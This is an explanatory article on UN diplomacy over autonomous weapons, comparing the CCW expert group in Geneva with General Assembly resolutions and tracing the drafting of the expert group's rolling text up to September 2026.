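# The UN General Assembly and the CCW Expert Group on Autonomous Weapons

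## The two forums and the Geneva talks up to 2022

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments discuss rules for such weapons in two United Nations forums. One is a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva (the expert group), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and decides by consensus. The other is the General Assembly in New York, which has adopted resolutions on the subject by majority vote since 2023. As of December 2026, there is no treaty specifically on these weapons. In November, the CCW's parties gave themselves two years to "elaborate" an international instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

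### How the forums differ

The CCW, which states adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty. Its restrictions on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in protocols rather than the main text, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a new protocol. The states that have joined the Convention, called High Contracting Parties, normally meet every year. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, which can open negotiations and set the expert group's mandate, the written instruction on what the group may do and by when.

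The CCW has 128 parties and the Assembly has 193 members. The Holy See and Palestine are parties to the CCW but not UN member states, so at least 67 UN members are outside the Convention. Egypt has signed it but not ratified it. Iran, Ghana and Zimbabwe were among the non-parties that sent observers in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Observers can follow the talks but cannot block a decision. However, international and non-governmental organisations may take part in the CCW group, while expert groups under the Assembly admit only UN member states, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin point out in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

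The two forums also differ in subject matter. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict and assesses them under international humanitarian law, which requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking. The expert group must stay within the "objectives and purposes" of the Convention, and delegates have disagreed about how much that excludes. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records a range of views on whether human rights law and international criminal law were relevant. The UN Charter allows the Assembly to take up any question of peace and security, so it can discuss a regional arms race or a police force's use of an autonomous weapon as well as the use of such weapons in war.

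The expert group must "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", a rule that the parties repeated in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of their annual meeting. Consensus here means adoption without a vote or a formal objection, so any one party can block a decision. In the Assembly, a draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, where every member state has a vote and a simple majority carries the draft. The full Assembly then votes on it. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the full Assembly on important questions, including recommendations on the maintenance of peace and security, and a simple majority on others. Abstentions do not count in either vote.

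An Assembly vote on weapons produces a recommendation. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report or put an item on next year's agenda, but it cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon. A CCW protocol can impose that obligation on the states that accept it. However, most of what the CCW parties adopt consists of principles, reports and mandates, which, like Assembly resolutions, create no treaty obligations.

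### What one objection does

At the Review Conference of November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swiss press report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 98. The United States and other states opposed a mandate to negotiate one, and under the consensus rule the American objection alone would have been enough to block it.

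The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegations had settled on "elaborate", as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). No delegation had to vote the proposal down. Consensus usually works this way in practice, with states saying what they will not accept and drafters changing the text until nobody objects. All parties, including the states that have the technology, go along with the result, but its wording is limited to what the most reluctant of them will accept.

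If the same proposal went to the Assembly and every supporter with a vote there voted for it, it would get at least 96 votes. The count of 98 supporters may include the Holy See and Palestine, which have no vote. With 96 votes in favour, the proposal would fail under a simple majority rule only if at least 96 of the other 97 members voted no, and under a two-thirds rule only if at least 49 did. Opposition on that scale would be surprising. The First Committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Any of those five that was a CCW party could have blocked the same text in Geneva.

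The comparison has two limits. First, campaign totals include states that are not parties to the CCW. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft, of which 66 were parties. Second, winning a vote in the General Assembly would have produced only a recommendation. Even a resolution that convened treaty talks could not make the United States or Russia attend.

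### From informal meetings to an expert group

According to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW took up the subject in 2013, when its parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW has kept the word "lethal" in its name for the topic ever since, although some delegations have argued that it is irrelevant because humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage.

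At the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, the parties created the expert group, turning the informal meetings into a standing process. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe this mandate as deliberately broad, because after three years of talks states still had very different views of what the problem was, and so of what to do about it. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept a mandate to explore.

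The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill in the chair. It concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy in armed conflict. In 2018 it met for ten days, with more than 80 parties taking part, and the disagreement that has run through the talks ever since was already in the open. Delegations put forward four kinds of response:

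- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations;
- a political declaration, which would set out principles such as the necessity of human control;
- more work on how existing law applies, including the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons;
- no further legal measures, on the view that humanitarian law already covers the matter.

In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Some delegations wanted to keep the existing mandate, and others thought it flexible enough. The group recommended ten more days of meetings on the same basis. The proposal that failed in November 2026 had therefore been under discussion in Geneva, in various forms, for eight years.

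### The eleven guiding principles

The group did agree in 2018 on a list of ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human–machine interaction. The CCW parties adopted the full list that November. Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, stressed how little had changed in a year, as paragraph (c) was the only addition. The other ten kept their wording, and the old (c) to (j) moved down a letter. The table groups the principles by theme and uses the 2019 lettering.

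| Theme | Principles, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| Law | (a) Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems. (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law. |
| Human role | (b) Humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. (c) Human–machine interaction should ensure that any use is lawful; its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon (added in 2019). (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. |
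| Risk | (f) States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical and cyber security, acquisition by terrorists and proliferation. (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, development, testing and deployment. |
| Policy | (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. (j) CCW measures should not hamper peaceful uses of it. |
| Forum | (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue. |

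The principles settled three points, at least politically. No state can argue within the CCW that autonomous weapons fall into a legal gap, because all parties have accepted principle (a). Under (b) and (d), no state can excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the machine. The third point, that the CCW is a proper place to deal with the issue, comes from (k), which states have relied on ever since. Under (k), the Convention "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue, within the limits of the treaty's own aims, which involve weighing military needs against humanitarian concerns.

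The wording of (k), "an" appropriate framework, leaves room for others. In the same year, 2019, delegations that wanted a binding instrument said it could be either a CCW protocol or a standalone treaty, according to the United Nations summary of the talks, so they evidently did not think (k) ruled out a standalone treaty. In 2018 the group had gone further and called the Convention an "ideal platform", but for "focused and participative discussions" rather than negotiations. The whole list was also without prejudice to the result of future discussions. Still, governments that want to keep the subject in Geneva can cite a sentence that every party accepted, while those that want to move it have no comparable text.

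The principles leave the harder questions open, the biggest being what humans must do. Principle (b) extends human responsibility across "the entire life cycle" of a weapon. On one reading, a state could satisfy it mainly through careful design, testing and training, with nobody supervising the weapon once it is in use. Principle (c) could have closed that gap, but it lists factors to consider without setting a minimum. The chair's summary shows that this was because delegations disagreed. Some called for direct human control in both design and use, but views diverged on real-time supervision, which many existing weapons do not allow. Some held that a person's judgement counts only if it comes reasonably close in time to the attack.

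States disagreed even about vocabulary. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement", and Australia also criticised "control" as open to contradictory readings. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the American delegation, despite criticism from Brazil and others. Nobody needed to oppose the term "human–machine interaction", because it doesn't specify who is in charge.

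States also disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons. They broadly accepted that autonomy is a spectrum and that target selection and engagement are the functions that matter. But in a late-night session in August 2019, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of these weapons, since many existing weapons have it. India wanted to focus on systems that learn or redefine their own mission, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. A definition limited to self-learning machines would leave out most weapons that armies already have, so the argument over definitions was also about how much a treaty would restrict its parties.

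States were also divided over whether existing law is sufficient. Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law, for instance by being more precise, and guiding principle (h) gives that argument some support. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought the weapons would undermine the law. Austria observed that each state conducts the legal reviews in principle (e) at its own discretion, so the reviews do not create an international standard.

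The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) welcomed the new principle on human–machine interaction. Governments were less sure what status the list of principles had. France and Germany presented it as part of a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, reported that the parties endorsed the principles by consensus at their November 2019 meeting after considerable debate, but could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument.

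### No negotiations, 2020 to 2022

The parties gave the group two more years to develop the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons and report to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The group failed to agree on a substantive report in either year. After the 2020 sessions, the chair could only issue a personal summary suggesting points on which consensus might be possible. One was that using a weapon is unlawful if its effects cannot be limited as humanitarian law requires. Another was that a human operator or commander must exercise judgement over the operational context. In 2021 the group met in August, in September and October, and from 2 to 8 December. According to Digital Watch, it could not reach consensus even on how to reflect its deliberations.

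The Sixth Review Conference opened the following week with no agreed recommendations. The parties did not open negotiations, but they extended the expert group's work into 2022. Extension is the likely outcome whenever a mandate runs out under the consensus rule, because states that want a treaty would rather continue the talks than lose them, and their opponents give up little by talking for another year.

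The group works under the Review Conference's rules and adopts its agenda at the start of a session, so a state can hold up the session before substantive discussion begins. In March 2022 Russia, which had invaded Ukraine less than two weeks earlier, objected to the agenda, and delegations held much of that week's discussion informally. The second session, in July, ended with a short report. It mainly stated that a state is internationally responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that involve autonomous weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. Both points follow from the law that already existed and from the 2019 principles.

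The proposals had developed more than the agreed text. One option now before the group was to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons on the basis of humanitarian law. This was an early form of what later became known as the two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. The group recommended that its work continue.

In October 2022, Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee on behalf of 70 states. A joint statement is not binding, but it needs neither consensus nor a vote. Austria, Brazil and Chile had asked the CCW for a negotiating mandate in 2018 but did not get one. In 2023, Austria tabled the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 43 co-sponsors.

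## 2023 to 2025: what the Assembly asked of the expert group

The Assembly adopted Austria's text in December 2023 as resolution 78/241. Austria and changing groups of partners followed it with resolution 79/62 in 2024 and resolution 80/57 in 2025. The table gives the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order, in the First Committee and in the plenary (the full Assembly).

| | 78/241 | 79/62 | 80/57 |
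| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors, including Austria | 43 | 27 | 31 |
| First Committee | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) |
| Plenary | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) |
| Against in the plenary | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
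| Main step | A report on states' views | Two days of talks in New York | An appeal to the CCW's parties |

### Resolution 78/241 and the Geneva mandate of 2023

An Assembly resolution opens with a preamble, which records opinions and earlier events, and ends with numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the requests and decisions. Only the first of the four operative paragraphs in resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), concerns the expert group. There, the Assembly stressed the urgent need for "the international community" to address the concerns that these weapons raise, "in particular through" the expert group. It did not ask the group to produce anything, but it asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report in 2024. The last paragraph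 put the subject on the next year's agenda.

Support fell from 164 votes in the First Committee to 152 in the plenary, mostly because fewer states voted. The UN General Assembly voting record shows that 26 members did not vote in the plenary on 22 December, ten more than in the committee. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted no, while the United States and Japan voted yes, according to Arab News Japan's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). Russia had already explained its position in the committee. According to the United Nations record of that meeting, its delegation said that the expert group struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests, that the key states in the field took part in it, and that the draft focused one-sidedly on risks.

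Between the two votes, from 15 to 17 November, the CCW's parties met in Geneva and gave the expert group a new mandate. Under the previous year's mandate, the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Its new task, according to the United Nations report of the 2023 meeting, was to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus, while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. An instrument can be anything from a political declaration to a treaty, so the wording again suited both sides of the treaty debate, but the group now had a particular text to produce. Because the drafting required consensus, as did the final report, any party could keep an element out.

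The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, but finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed delegates in New York in May 2025 (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" and said the group had never been given three years before.

There is little public evidence that the First Committee's vote, two weeks earlier, led to this stronger mandate, though it may well have helped. The group was due to report to the November meeting anyway, so the parties had to decide what it would do next regardless of the vote. Their final report does not mention the Assembly's draft. They also worked out the mandate behind closed doors. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, notes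 that civil society could not follow those discussions.

### The Secretary-General's report and the 2026 target

The report that the Assembly had requested came out in August 2024, with the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*). The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes states' positions on the choice of forum but doesn't count them, referring only to "many" or "several" states. Many considered the expert group the appropriate forum for discussions. Several noted that it includes the states with the most advanced capabilities, and several regretted its slow pace. States disagreed over whether talks elsewhere would support the group or fragment the work.

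The replies show a good deal of support for a treaty, but little for negotiating it in the General Assembly. Several states valued the Assembly's inclusive membership, but the idea that it could begin treaty negotiations appears only with the phrase "the view was expressed", which UN drafters tend to use for an opinion that few delegations hold. By contrast, several states supported negotiating a CCW protocol. Argentina, for example, called the CCW the appropriate forum, but accepted that discussion elsewhere might help with universality and with links to subjects such as cybersecurity and transport.

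In his own conclusions to the report, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated a call that he and the president of the ICRC had made in October 2023 for states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and would regulate all others. He did not say which forum should negotiate it. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil their mandate as soon as possible and other states to join the Convention or attend as observers. He recommended that the Assembly discuss the issue further and suggested that states could hold informal consultations on his report.

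The 2026 target was a binding instrument, but the Geneva mandate required the expert group only to give the Review Conference a set of elements by the end of that year. Agreeing a binding instrument went beyond that mandate, as in den Bosch told the delegates in New York. Even if the group had finished a year early, the parties would have had to agree by consensus to open negotiations and then complete them within months. The target was therefore never realistic in the CCW unless the states that opposed a treaty changed their position.

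### Resolution 79/62 and the New York consultations

In resolution 79/62, the Assembly took up the suggestion of informal consultations and tied them closely to the expert group's work in Geneva. Delegates were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the group's mandate and in a way that helped fulfil it, according to the operative paragraphs on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). They could discuss proposals and issues that the group had not yet covered in detail. All member and observer states could participate fully, as could the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry.

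Campaigners had hoped for a stronger text. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blames the lack of a negotiating mandate on a small number of states, notably the United States, that vigorously opposed one. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) complains that a few "highly-militarised states" got the text narrowed. Both organisations want a treaty and are not neutral, but if their account is right, the sponsors still bargained even though the Assembly could decide by majority vote. They could probably have passed a stronger text, but settled for one that almost no state would vote against.

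Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg co-sponsored the 2023 resolution but neither of the later ones. In May 2025 all six joined a 21-state statement, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2025), which argued that a process outside the expert group would be a step backwards. They evidently preferred the Assembly to collect views rather than hold its own talks.

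In the plenary, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, as recorded in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. India and Mali no longer voted no. In the First Committee, Russia had also voted against ten individual paragraphs, including those that convened the consultations. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the goal of both resolutions unacceptable.

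The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 states attended, at least two dozen of them from states outside the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). These states could only have been observers in Geneva. Much of the discussion concerned human rights law, international criminal law and ethics, which have received less attention in the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*.

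Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland said that autonomous weapons endanger the right to life or are incompatible with it. Austria, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those worried that nobody could be held legally responsible for an unlawful attack. *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* (Acheson, 2025) describes a debate that covered police forces and border guards as well as armies. Malawi warned that algorithms in these weapons would be a "catalyst of wanton killing" driven by prejudice over skin colour or gender, and Privacy International, a campaign group, asked where the data used to identify targets would come from. Some participants proposed treaty provisions on assistance to victims and environmental clean-up.

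Views on remedies differed. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research suggested that more inclusive datasets could reduce bias. Acheson, who favours a ban, objected that this would give armies and police even more personal data without people's consent. A few delegations said that states only needed to implement existing humanitarian law faithfully.

The military powers said little on these themes. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which lists the speakers in each session, shows that the United States, China, India, Israel and Russia all spoke after the briefing on the expert group's work, but only Russia spoke again, in the session on law. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Ireland and Mexico spoke in most of the thematic sessions. The New York consultations had broadened the discussion, but mainly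 among states that already wanted a treaty.

The meeting had no formal way to pass its results to the expert group in Geneva. UNODA published statements and closing remarks from the meeting, but no agreed conclusions for the group to consider. The group's main link to the meeting was in den Bosch, who briefed the delegates and took questions. He said such meetings raised topics that his group left out because its mandate was narrow, the matter was urgent and it had few meeting days. That day he also circulated a new version of the rolling text, his evolving draft of the elements, but he had revised it after the group's March session, so it could not reflect the New York discussion.

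When the expert group met again in September, delegates argued over the group's existing questions of how to characterise autonomous weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Delegates who attended both meetings may have taken ideas from one to the other, but information passed most clearly from Geneva to New York. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) reports that In den Bosch briefed delegates in New York again in October, alongside the First Committee.

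### Resolution 80/57 and the American vote

In 2025 the Assembly turned to the CCW's parties directly. The third operative paragraph of resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), calls on them to "work towards completing the set of elements", and to do so "with a view to future negotiations". The preamble describes the rolling text as "a significant milestone" in the expert group's work.

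In 2023, the Assembly had addressed the international community and left the drafting of a report to the Secretary-General. In 2024, its main decision was to convene its own talks, on terms that protected the expert group's mandate. In 2025, it told the CCW's parties what their work should lead to. The Assembly took the "set of elements" from the parties' own 2023 mandate and added the reference to negotiations. The parties had agreed to formulate elements, but not that anyone would negotiate on them. The Assembly did not specify where negotiations would take place, when they would start or whether the result would be binding.

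The Assembly planned less work of its own as it asked more of the expert group in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) expresses regret that the resolution did not mandate another round of consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" of an unspecified kind. The adopted text also omitted an affirmation that international criminal law, one subject of the New York talks, applies to autonomous weapons. That affirmation had appeared in resolution 79/62 and in the UN General Assembly draft of October 2025.

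A remark by Secretary-General Guterres changed in a similar way. In his video message to the May consultations, he said that the work of "you and others around the world", including work in the CCW, was moving in the right direction. The preamble of resolution 80/57 presents this as a remark about work in the CCW alone.

The reference to negotiations was the most contested part of the resolution. The United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the text or parts of it, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the results. In the plenary, the third operative paragraph, which contained the reference, passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. It had the fewest votes in favour and the most against of any paragraph voted on separately. There was no separate vote on the praise for the rolling text.

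Six states voted against the resolution as a whole in the plenary, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). One was the United States, which had voted for the first resolution and had not opposed the second. China, Iran and Türkiye were among the seven that abstained.

The United States explained its vote most fully on a different resolution from the same session, which concerned military uses of AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted against this resolution after voting for a similar text in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said that the Trump administration, which had taken office in January 2025, would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation saw the resolution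 as a first step towards centralised global control of a critical technology and of American forces. Klare connects this view with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

The same reasoning probably explains much of the vote on resolution 80/57, but not all of it, because the United States did not reject UN talks on autonomous weapons. Two weeks before the committee vote, in the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it called the expert group "the best forum for multilateral work" on them and welcomed the year's progress. It also allowed the Assembly's general resolution on the CCW to pass without a vote. The United States therefore probably also objected to resolution 80/57's call for future negotiations. American policy on negotiations had hardly changed, since the Biden administration had opposed a negotiating mandate in 2024. But that administration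 had worked to keep negotiations out of the text and then did not vote against it, while its successor voted against a resolution that set up no new process.

None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations in New York. In the last paragraph of resolution 80/57, the Assembly put autonomous weapons on the agenda of its next session. That session would begin in September 2026, two months before the CCW's Review Conference.

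## 2024 to 2026: the rolling text and the end of the mandate

The expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings on its set of elements, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. At the first session of 2024, states put forward proposals and positions. In den Bosch combined these with the group's earlier work in a single draft, the rolling text, which he presented at the second session. He described this method to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

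The draft of July 2024, which Article 36 (2024) republished with comments, opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a five-part version from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opens with the same words. A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally and reopen it in the last week.

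| Part | Main content in December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| I. Characterisation | A lethal autonomous weapons system combines weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. |
| II. Existing law | Humanitarian law applies fully to the development and use of these weapons. It binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. |
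| III. Prohibitions, control and limits | No one may use such weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, or if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Human judgement and control is needed, with limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements. |
| IV. Risk reduction | States should carry out legal reviews, testing and training, and should reduce bias in data and operators' over-reliance on machines. |
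| V. Accountability | Humans and states remain responsible. States must act against violations and have ways to investigate incidents. |

The structure follows the two-tier approach, but the prohibitions mostly apply existing humanitarian law to a new kind of weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft of July 2026 as a basis for negotiations but asked for two stricter rules, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a limit allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC noted that earlier versions had contained this second rule but the July draft did not.

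Not every change weakened the text. In den Bosch presented the December version to observers in January 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that some of them complained that agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. By July the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law. In the final week, in den Bosch kept the paragraph and added an explanation of the terms.

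### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The characterisation in part I determines which weapons the rest of the text covers. Some observers disliked the word "identify" because a system would have to perform three tasks on its own, rather than two, to be covered. To address this concern, In den Bosch added a sentence under which a system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

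Delegates were still discussing the paragraph on the last afternoon, 4 September 2026, when in den Bosch read an agreed understanding into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the characterisation by calling its autonomous mode secondary.

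He also explained that a "specific group of targets" meant targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out an attack had picked out themselves. A system that is given only a class of targets and chooses among them still counts as autonomous, which implies that a weapon sent against a group picked out by people does not. Delegations had asked for this clarification, so the wording was evidently not clear enough on its own. A 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is titled *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?*

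### How the passage on human control changed

The November 2024 version would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. A weapon that operated without them would have been unlawful for that reason alone.

By December 2025, the rolling text had replaced the prohibition with a requirement on how states use the weapons. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should ensure" it through measures that include operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limiting the scale of an operation. States should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and either be able to deactivate it in time or build in a means of self-destruction or self-deactivation.

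At the March 2026 session, the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that many delegations rejected this wording as too weak. The draft that in den Bosch circulated in July kept "human judgement and control".

In the final week he suggested reversing the order, to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains much of the debate that followed. Israel welcomed the change. It argued that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control while a weapon operates, whereas humans can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission and decide to activate the system. The United Kingdom also supported the new order, arguing that human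 control is only one of the controls that armed forces use. Canada and Greece preferred the original but could accept the new phrase if the paragraph made the human role clear. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same session, had urged delegates to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgement".

Few speakers in the debate wanted a person to supervise every moment of an attack. Singapore objected to an amendment under which humans would have kept the ability to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. It said that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond to incoming threats, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but said that humans must control the weapon's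 effects in each attack.

The larger disagreement was over whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC considered them a minimum and held that all of them applied to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and thought the right measures depended on the circumstances. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional.

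Den Bosch's later summary and a Turkish statement on the last day both indicate that the phrase "control and human judgement" survived into the final text. The purpose of the requirement had also changed, from compliance with "international law, in particular" humanitarian law to compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed similar wording for a neighbouring paragraph. The new wording can include human rights law where that law applies in war, but gives less support for extending the rules to policing.

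Supporters of a treaty lost a prohibition and the direct link between "human" and "control", both of which were in the draft of November 2024. But the text requires control and describes how armed forces should exercise it, which is more than supporters had in 2019, when the group removed "human control" from its report altogether.

### Late deletions and the final compromise

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the final report and listed his changes. The most important was the removal of the former paragraph 34. Under the equivalent paragraph in the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, an exception that some observers had called a loophole.

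According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch removed the paragraph because some delegations could not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He said the paragraph could be part of future negotiations. The prohibitions on use remained, but the text no longer had a separate rule for the period before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Armenia, which worried about transfers and diversion, regretted that the revised draft did not address them.

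Most of the delegations that spoke first that day could accept the draft. South Korea said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph but did not oppose the text.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September, perhaps because of the diplomatic custom of stopping the clock, which officially keeps a session on its last day however late it runs. On Friday afternoon, in den Bosch had announced that the parties would "stop the clock" and meet again at 7.30 p.m.

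At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that "a few delegations" had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute". In den Bosch called the result "monumental". He told the same meeting that the report was not "the preferred outcome of any single delegation" and that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions.

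Both descriptions fit the record. The late changes removed or weakened provisions that supporters of a treaty wanted, and the consensus rule let their opponents insist on those changes. But the opponents also accepted more than they thought necessary. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control, yet it had joined consensus on a text with prohibitions and measures of control. Russia's concession was limited, because the elements are not binding and the group adopted them "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument.

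Türkiye set out its conditions a few hours before the adoption. In its view, the elements create no new legal obligations, and "must" refers only to duties each state already has. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, whereas Austria wanted to use the same text as the basis for a treaty.

### The states ready to negotiate

As the drafting continued, more and more states declared that the text was good enough to negotiate on. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitor linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, traces the count. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 states, and the total reached 46 by the end of that year. In March 2026, another 26 states joined, many of them through a statement by the CCW's African parties, bringing the total to 72. By 4 September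 2026 it was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the Convention's parties.

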